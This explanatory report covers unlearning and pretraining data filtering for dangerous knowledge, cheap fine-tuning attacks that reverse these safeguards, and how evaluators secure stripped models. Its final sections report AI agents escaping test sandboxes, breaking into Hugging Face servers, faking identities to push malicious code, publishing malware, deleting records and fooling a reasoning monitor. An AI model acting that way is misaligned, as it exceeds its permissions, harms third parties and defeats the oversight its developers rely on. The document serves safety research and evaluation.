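None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. At about a cent a step, the rate in the earlier cost example for a model of this size, 16 steps would cost about 16 cents.

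The best prompt attack on Representation Rerouting added just two points, while tampering added forty, so the method would have looked almost perfect in a test that used only prompts. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but its conversation score was 0.12, against 0.78 for the original model, and Che and colleagues found that it often had difficulty producing fluent text.

Che and colleagues' attacks recovered less of the knowledge RMU targets than Łucki and colleagues' attacks did. This is weak evidence that RMU is more robust than Łucki and colleagues' tests suggested, because the two studies used different base models, and Che and colleagues used standard attacks, whereas Łucki and colleagues adapted theirs to the defence.

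### Training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs

Most of these methods change the original weights until the model behaves as though it lacked the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether this could remove the knowledge even if the model imitated that behaviour perfectly. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, treating Korean as the knowledge to remove, and another on English alone as an ideal for comparison.

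They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model still relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new model trained from random weights on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

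Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights learns only what those outputs convey, so it doesn't learn knowledge that the teacher has but that doesn't appear in its outputs. In practice a developer has no ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues used teachers that had gone through RMU or one of two other unlearning methods. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was limited when the teacher was poor. For example, RMU had damaged the arithmetic model's addition and subtraction while leaving some of its multiplication and division, and the student trained on that model resisted relearning less well.

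Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student starts from:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights and β sets their scale. When α is 0, the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model. Raising α destroys more of what the weights held, including the hidden knowledge, but repairing the student then takes more computing. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

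If that ratio held for a leading model, few developers would pay for UNDO just to make unlearning last. But many already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. For them, unlearning the dangerous material before distillation would add little to the cost.

The evidence for UNDO is weaker on realistic dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, and tested it on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions under seven kinds of relearning attack. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced safety and ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, using text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They may be right, but dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology far more than Korean does with English, so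 a longer run might not reproduce the earlier success.

### Claims of resistance in 2026

Newer methods try to make unlearning last without training a new model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning easily reverses RMU because RMU mostly changes activations along the few directions in which they vary most. The paper proposes a variant that changes activations only along the remaining directions.

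*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) adds a defence called BECON to NPO. After fine-tuning on 60 dangerous examples, a Zephyr model with NPO alone answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 36% for one with both NPO and BECON. But the attack was small, since earlier tests used up to a thousand examples. These results also come from the methods' own developers, and the history of TAR and RepNoise is a good reason to wait for outside tests. *REBEL* (2026) tested several widely used unlearning methods and found that prompts adapted to the model could often recover knowledge that had seemed to be gone in ordinary tests.

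Even complete removal would not guarantee slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small text model to do a task, then scrubbed the ability until its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Relearning took about 250 steps on average, compared with about 75 for a model that had never learned the task. In one run, they then rewrote the scrubbed model's weights in an equivalent form that left every output unchanged, and the relearning time fell from 280 steps to 25. The scrubbing had apparently made the weights hard to train, which an attacker could undo with little effort. One run on a tiny model is weak evidence of how large this effect would be in large models. An attacker would also still need examples of the missing material, even if relearning were fast.

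### What an evaluator has to test

An evaluator can estimate the worst case for an ordinary open-weight model by removing its refusals, but the same test could be falsely reassuring for an unlearned model. On Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, accuracy times compliance, the RMU version of Zephyr would score only 0.30 in biology even if it complied with every request. The original model would score 0.64, and guessing alone would give 0.25. The evaluator might conclude that the release was harmless when training on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the knowledge. A worst-case estimate for an unlearned model therefore requires restoring its knowledge as well as removing its refusals.

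The way an evaluator removes refusals could also affect the result. Łucki and colleagues needed little unrelated training to restore hidden knowledge, so fine-tuning meant only to make the model compliant might restore it by accident. A direct edit to the weights might leave it hidden. Evaluators therefore need to measure knowledge again after removing refusals, and separately try to restore it.

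If unlearning only hid the knowledge, outsiders can restore it for a few cents, so the evaluator's copy adds little hazard. If unlearning removed the knowledge, the evaluator has to find dangerous material and train the model on it. The resulting model, like a capability-trained variant, would give a thief dangerous knowledge that the public weights lack.

The developer may also still have the model from before unlearning. An evaluator can use it to estimate what an attacker might restore, without assembling any dangerous training data. Li and colleagues propose giving approved users, such as virologists and security testers, access to this unrestricted model while everyone else gets the unlearned one. Even if the unlearned model were released openly and outsiders could not restore its knowledge, a leak of the earlier model would give them what unlearning had removed.

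## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during pretraining

Most unlearning methods fail because they leave dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, where a little training on harmless data can bring it back. Data filtering avoids this problem because a model that has never seen the material has no hidden knowledge to recover. But the developer must decide what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training, and then find it among hundreds of millions of documents.

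### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most thorough public test of filtering in open-weight language models. They work mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. Their filter works in stages:

1. A language model reads about 15,000 research papers related to biological threats and lists scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. After a second check, the list has 6,178 terms.
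2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this point.
3. A small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the dangerous material.
4. The program discards the documents that score above a threshold and keeps the others.

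The word search takes almost no computing power, and the classifier has to read less than a tenth of the documents. Building and running the whole filter added 0.83% to the computing power needed to train a model.

The word list alone caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Discarding everything it flags therefore removes a lot of ordinary biology. Relying on the classifier keeps more of that biology but also lets more dangerous text through. O'Brien and colleagues tried both approaches. Their strictest version, which used only the word list, removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

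They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design, on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered data for the others, repeating a little of the filtered data to keep the amount of training equal. None of the models had chat training, so they had no refusals to strip, and differences between them reflect what they had learned.

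### What the filtered models had not learned

O'Brien and colleagues found that the biology part of WMDP, the test used for most of the unlearning results, is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. In a harder version of the test, they gave the model only the question and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately, so it could not compare the options.

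The table shows the results. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. The last column is the average score across the general knowledge test and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
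| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier added for the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability, whereas TAR had damaged it. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder biology test, but on multiple choice they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill and some from knowledge of ordinary biology.

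Unfamiliarity with the quiz format does not explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on dangerous biology, though the filter might have removed examples of biology quizzes. O'Brien and colleagues gave one model of each kind extra practice on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, and both improved by about two points on dangerous biology. A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model didn't know much either, beating guessing by only 11 points on the harder test. Filtering a model that would otherwise have been an expert might leave more knowledge behind.

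### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on research papers about the dangerous subject for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They knew of no earlier test of this kind that used as many steps or examples on a language model with at least a billion weights. The filtered models resisted the attack better than unfiltered ones protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous text. They reported a more than tenfold improvement over existing post-training defences.

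Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not affect the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The most important difference from the defences in the last two sections is that an attacker needs relevant data to undo filtering, whereas harmless data was enough to undo TAR, RepNoise and RMU.

Filtering did less well against direct changes to the models' internal activations. These changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their scores on the harder test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model reduced the attack's effect. The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about biological threats, but this did not help overall and raised the models' scores on some tests.

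The resistance is modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very many, because anyone able to run 100 can easily run thousands more. They expect getting good data to be harder. Citing the more than $200,000 spent on WMDP, they suggest that a training set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That estimate is loose, because the WMDP figure includes paying experts to write test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The WMDP papers are also a fairly harmless stand-in, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works.

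### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the summary, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

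How much this weakness matters depends on how much help the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so it may offer little extra help. Their test can't show whether that is true, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. It measured whether a model could find an answer in the summary. A novice would benefit more from a model that could explain a difficult paper or combine information from several, and a more capable filtered model would presumably be better at both.

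Filtering also does little to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model, one of which other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered version was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance, and it was easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which it can learn only from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience. Removing refusals from a filtered chat model would therefore probably be as easy as from any other. The stripped variant would try to answer every question but would know less about the filtered topics.

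### The cost of reversing the filter

The UK AI Security Institute has since published an estimate of the cost of undoing filtering, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Using the figures for the attack on Deep Ignorance, they calculated that one full fine-tuning run takes close to 10 hours on a single high-end processor, or about $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The rate in the earlier cost example gives a similar figure of about $44 for training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens.

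That is hundreds of times the 16 cents that was enough to undo most unlearning methods, but it would not deter anyone who had a use for the model. Like O'Brien and colleagues, Maiwald and colleagues caution that the estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset, which may not be true, and that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Nearly all of the difficulty of converting a filtered model therefore lies in getting the data and having the skill to use it.

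The study's own experiments use models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict how proteins behave, and developers usually release the weights. Because the models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, some developers have left viral data out of training. To test how much this precaution achieves, Maiwald and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on complete data and on data without viral proteins. They also tried narrower filters at most sizes.

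The broadest filters reduced the models' ability to predict viral proteins but hardly changed their accuracy on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened with each increase in model size. One test measured the correlation between a model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and 0.071 for filtered ones. On other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231 respectively.

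However, the loss was uneven across virus families. One family accounted for about three quarters of it in one of the main tests, and in the mutation test that family was the only one for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss. For some families, the unfiltered model already performed poorly, so the filter had little to remove.

Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance. The table shows the computing needed for the filtered model to match the unfiltered one at predicting viral sequences, the ability that took the most computing to recover. Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar range for the largest model, and the figures for the other two use the same rate.

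| Model size | Arithmetic operations to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ | about $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ | about $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ | $47–79 |

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute needed for recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Larger models need more compute for each token, and they may also need more tokens to catch up. Between 150 and 650 million weights, the total compute rose about tenfold or more, so the number of tokens must have risen too. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the compute per token rose 4.1-fold. That alone would put the largest model at roughly 17 to 19 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is inside the measured range. The last increase may therefore only reflect the greater compute needed to train bigger models, which unfiltered models need as well. An earlier study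 of text models, which Maiwald and colleagues cite, found that the share of training tokens needed for recovery did not grow with size.

Maiwald and colleagues found that their largest filtered model could recover some of its lost performance without any of the missing sequences. After fine-tuning on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations in one set of tests and 33% in another, less similar set. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. These results are a reason not to treat missing data as an absolute barrier, at least where the permitted subject closely resembles the forbidden one.

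Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the model family's original developers used. Longer training might have made the filter more effective. Their tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm. The researchers also left out the cost of collecting data, which is reasonable for proteins because most sequences are public. A language model filtered for rarer material could be harder to convert, although the computing would still be cheap.

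### A challenge to the Deep Ignorance result

Rosati and colleagues, who define resistance by the number of updates an attacker needs, have questioned whether the missing knowledge slowed the attacks on Deep Ignorance. They rewrote the weights of the most strictly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart, using the same method as in their test on a scrubbed text model. The method changes how fast a model learns while leaving every output unchanged. It takes a single pass through part of the model and uses no data.

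They then fine-tuned each version briefly on biology questions for 293 updates, and repeated this three times with the questions in a different order each time. The table shows average accuracy afterwards on the questions used in the attack and on 100 others.

| Model | Questions used in the attack | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
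| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In the first column, a change that needed few resources and didn't alter the model's outputs erased the gap between the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. The last row is also a problem for anyone who relies on such tests, because an unfiltered model that had seen all the dangerous text could look as resistant as a filtered one after a change that removed nothing.

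The experiment is good evidence that attack speed does not reliably measure how much a model knows. Testers who compare how fast two models relearn should try such rewrites before attributing any difference to the data.

This result is much weaker evidence that filtering achieves nothing. Accuracy on the questions used in the attack partly reflects memorisation. On the other questions, the change that speeds up learning closed about three fifths of the gap, and the filtered model still trailed by six points. That remaining gap is uncertain, because there were only three runs and 100 questions, and results varied by two to five points between runs. The comparison also favours the filtered model, because Rosati and colleagues did not test the unfiltered model with the same change, which might have sped up its learning too. They tested one pair of models, and their attack was far shorter than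 the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used.

The rewriting also did not give the filtered model any knowledge. The model's answers stayed the same until the attack supplied relevant questions to learn from, so the attack still needed data. At one point Rosati and colleagues write that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once this effect is considered, which goes further than their results. Their discussion is more careful and describes the finding as a limit on what developers can certify, not on the usefulness of filtering.

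### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents. It also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and security testers with good reasons to want it. Other methods let the model learn the material but direct it into a small, marked part of the network that the developer can later remove.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea and tested it on a model with 0.7 billion weights. During training, the researchers applied the updates from a few virology-related words only to a designated part of the network. After they removed that part and retrained the rest on some virology text, the model's loss had risen by 0.182 on dangerous biology but only 0.032 on ordinary text.

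Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They divide the weights into a large general part, θ_g, and a small removable part, θ_r, and treat three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as dangerous, the whole model makes its predictions, but training changes only θ_r.
- On text labelled as safe, the program switches θ_r off, so the general part learns to work without it.
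- On text with no clear label, training proceeds normally and can change both parts.

One training run then yields two models:

full model = (θ_g, θ_r)

public model = (θ_g, 0)

This method has an advantage over filtering on the third kind of text. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the document stays in the training data and the model learns from it in full. With this method, once the removable part has begun to specialise, it tends to absorb similar material even without a label. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the public model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million tokens.

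In a more realistic test they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of one trained on everything:

| Method | Tokens of biology text to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
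| Removable parameters | 92 million |

The removable part therefore matched the strictest filter without discarding the neighbouring subjects. Training was 5 to 6% less efficient. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could supply the missing text in a prompt, which is also the main weakness of filtered models. They describe the work as a proof of concept because the models were far too small to test directly for dangerous abilities.

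In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million weights separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be turned on or off independently, which gives 16 possible versions. With filtering, a developer would have to train a separate model for each version.

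The researchers express performance as the fraction of an ordinary training run that would have produced the same result. Removing a module brought the model close to one trained on filtered data, at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights. When they labelled only half of the training data, the model with removable modules scored 0.60 (lower is better) on the subjects it was meant to lack, while a filtered model scored 0.85.

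Roland and colleagues also found that the removal survived fine-tuning much better than unlearning did, but they fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of the number O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a larger attack to recover some of the ability, as it would in a filtered model. They trained each of the two largest models only once, and they don't know whether later chat training would blur the separation. If a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one, perhaps no method can separate them cleanly.

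These methods require training a model from the beginning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to already trained mixture-of-experts models, a common type in which a routing program sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. The method adds new sub-networks, trains the dangerous knowledge into them while the original ones lose it, and then removes the new ones. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this cut accuracy on dangerous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed accuracy on general knowledge by less than 3 points.

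After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the cut-down Qwen model's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The best competing unlearning method went from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, the removable sub-networks stay attached during this further training and are cut off afterwards, so the result is better evidence of resistance when a developer keeps improving the model before release than when an attacker has only the public version. They also use a light round of RMU to clean up what remains in the old sub-networks, and earlier attacks on RMU are a reason to test that step separately.

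### The fuller model as a single dangerous artefact

Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all see an advantage in letting developers choose between a full model and a cut-down one. The public gets the version without the dangerous knowledge, and the developer keeps the full one for approved users. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could remove the modules containing that knowledge before publishing a model's weights.

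This arrangement is the clearest case of hazard concentrated in a single artefact. The full model contains exactly what the developer removed from the public version, whereas a refusal-stripped copy of an ordinary open-weight model contains nothing that the public weights lack. A thief would not have to collect data or know how to fine-tune, which are the two main difficulties in converting the public version. The stolen model might also be better than a converted one, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a subject after pretraining can work less well than including it from the start. By the earlier formula, the full model's marginal hazard is close to the maximum, provided that no other available model has the same knowledge.

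The dangerous part can also be small. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model, each module had about 49 million weights, or 6% of the total. Switching one on restored the missing ability to the level of an ordinary model and changed nothing else. If the rest of the model were public, leaking the module alone would be almost as serious as leaking the whole model, so the developer would have to guard the module just as well.

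Filtering doesn't stop a model from using the missing material when it is supplied later, and a developer could exploit this weakness to avoid keeping a second model trained on that material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could give trusted users access to a database of the material, which the model would consult when needed. The company would still have to protect the database, but a thief would get documents rather than a model that had already learned from them.

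Like the full models, unfiltered twins hold knowledge that their filtered counterparts lack. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs, but this probably added very little hazard because the model is weak. It answered 52.8% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly, while Google's Gemma 3, with only 4 billion weights, scored 61.0% and an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 chat model scored 72.4%. Anyone looking for help with biology could already download a better model. Publication also had a clear benefit, because Rosati and colleagues needed both models for their challenge. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filter had removed, which fits their view that an attacker's main problem is getting data.

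Maiwald and colleagues were more cautious and released no weights, filtered or unfiltered, and no fine-tuning code. They judged that the low cost of recovery was itself hazardous information, but published it because it showed the need for other safeguards.

An unfiltered version of a leading model would be a greater hazard, because no better model would be publicly available. So far, the cost of a second pretraining run has been a strong reason not to make one. Methods that produce both versions in a single run remove that cost, so a developer who adopts them will have an unfiltered version to guard whether or not an evaluator asks for it.

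## How evaluators keep their variants, and what has gone wrong

Anyone who makes a stripped variant, or keeps an unfiltered model, has to keep it secure. Exposure, q in the earlier formula, is the chance that an evaluator's variant reaches someone who would misuse it. This can happen if someone steals or leaks the variant, or if the evaluator publishes the weights. A variant can also do harm by itself during a test. In July 2026 this happened at OpenAI, and models tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to do the same.

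### Theft, publication and accidents

The worry about theft and leaks from evaluators rests mainly on argument. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, knowledge that would help an attacker if it leaked. They add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. They present these as possibilities, and think outside evaluators are unlikely to leak a company's secrets.

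Developers treat theft as a serious threat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences that began in April, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to the systems that hold model weights. These precautions show that the company fears theft, but they don't show how likely it is.

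Some people publish these models deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues put their unfiltered models online, and Hugging Face lists thousands of stripped ones. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites one company's figure of 22 million downloads in 30 days, which the company used to portray Hugging Face as a major distribution point for models with no safety layer. The figure is a sign of demand but weak evidence about evaluators, because anyone can strip an open model and upload the result. One user can also download many models.

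Accidents during tests have the best documentation of the three, and they do not fit the earlier formula. Unlike a theft, an accident does just as much harm to people outside the test when similar models are freely available. If t is the chance that testing the variant causes such harm, and Hₜ is the expected harm when it does, the total becomes roughly:

marginal hazard = q(1 − p)H + tHₜ

The accident term, tHₜ, does not depend on p, so it remains even when stripped copies of the same model are free to download. It is larger for tests in which the model runs programs and attacks computer networks than for tests in which it only answers biology questions and can hardly cause an accident.

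### Who holds the weights

An evaluator who strips the refusals from an open-weight model holds the full weights of the resulting variant. When FAR.AI did this to Llama 3, it had the weights of each stripped copy to protect. Outside evaluators of closed models usually send requests through an API to a model running on the developer's computers. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access if the evaluator sees only the model's output, and note that it can include a helpful-only version. An evaluator can therefore test a model without refusals while the developer keeps the weights.

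SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example. On October 26, SecureBio, the nonprofit that also helped test gpt-oss, got access to several versions of OpenAI's new flagship model, all built on the same underlying weights. Some had the full protections that customers would get. Another had the external biology filters switched off but kept the refusals trained into the model. A "railfree" version, which OpenAI has not released, had neither. The report says SecureBio was given access, and OpenAI supplied an updated version partway through, which suggests but does not prove that the weights stayed with OpenAI.

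Comparing the versions exposed a fault that tests of the fully protected model would have missed. One benchmark measures whether a model will help someone evade the safety screening that DNA suppliers carry out. GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request with all protections in place, but it refused just 2.1% when only the external filters were off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused everything without those filters. Anyone who got past the filters would therefore have met little resistance from the new model. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters.

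The railfree version scored 69.8% on the same benchmark, which showed how much capability the refusals had hidden. The railfree GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher, at 72.8%. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model. It had 18 days of access, which is long by recent standards. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, one of them AISI, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

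Published guidance on these arrangements is new. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the risks of letting outsiders test closed models, based on three workshops and advice from 39 experts. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published it with support from Google. The paper's seven risk categories include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the test. The severity of each risk depends on the evaluator's level of access, which ranges from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure.

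Remote access deals with only some of these risks. The evaluator never receives the weights, but someone who steals the evaluator's login can use the unprotected model until the developer notices. Hurel and colleagues therefore base their controls on familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and assuming that an attacker will eventually get in. They did not consider open models, where the developer cannot revoke access.

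### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its own models with ExploitGym, a test in which models have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI meant them to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got round its controls, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, comparable in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage.

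The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers and broke into its systems. Between July 10 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

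OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' refusals of cybersecurity requests and left off the filters that block such work in its products. It wanted to measure the most the models could do so that it could decide what protections they would need before release. This is the usual reason for making a stripped variant.

Afterwards OpenAI found that the filters it normally uses on its products would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. But ExploitGym requires agents to attack software, so the filters would probably have flagged legitimate attempts too, and might have prevented the accident only by blocking the whole test.

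Other protections would have interfered less. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the test with the standing instructions and supporting software from its coding product. This cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of the previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this result may overstate how well they would catch something new.

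Better monitoring would have helped only if people had also acted on it. In late May, one internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

OpenAI eventually secured the research model much as a careful evaluator might secure a dangerous variant. By July 23 it had shut down work on the model's family and locked down the weights by moving them to restricted storage, removing the copies from their original locations and starting to change the encryption keys. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred researchers from using it. It then found one more saved version from the same family, which it shut down on July 29. If a developer can overlook a copy of its own model during an emergency, an evaluator who keeps many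 variants needs a reliable list of them before anything goes wrong.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI had a separate incident later that month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs altogether. It gave the models internet access because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, which it was allowed to do as a trusted tester.

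In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

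AISI had chosen to open the internet connection, so nothing escaped from isolation here. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Errors in some of the tasks also led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond those tasks. The errors don't fully explain the behavior, because Mythos 5 did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed.

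The model's own training was also at fault. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A filter might have blocked the attacks, but the model would still have tried to carry them out.

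The version of Mythos 5 that AISI tested was also less unusual than a typical evaluator's variant, because Anthropic gives selected partners, not only evaluators, access to the model without cybersecurity safeguards.

Evaluators can also connect a model to the internet by mistake. Anthropic investigated four incidents in tests built by one outside partner, in which the models ran without filters. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the test's fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

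Anthropic discovered three of these incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. It found the fourth in August, about seven months after it happened. An evaluator may therefore not know that its variant has caused harm, and the number of known accidents is probably lower than the true number.

Anthropic also tested which protections would have caught the three incidents it examined in depth. The filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's more favourable results with the same general approach.

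### How far the incidents apply to open-weight models

All these incidents involved closed models, and the models' own actions caused the harm, not an outsider obtaining their weights. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often evaluators lose stripped variants. ThreatDown, a security company that tracks models without guardrails, also cautions that the models it tracks did not cause the break-in at Hugging Face.

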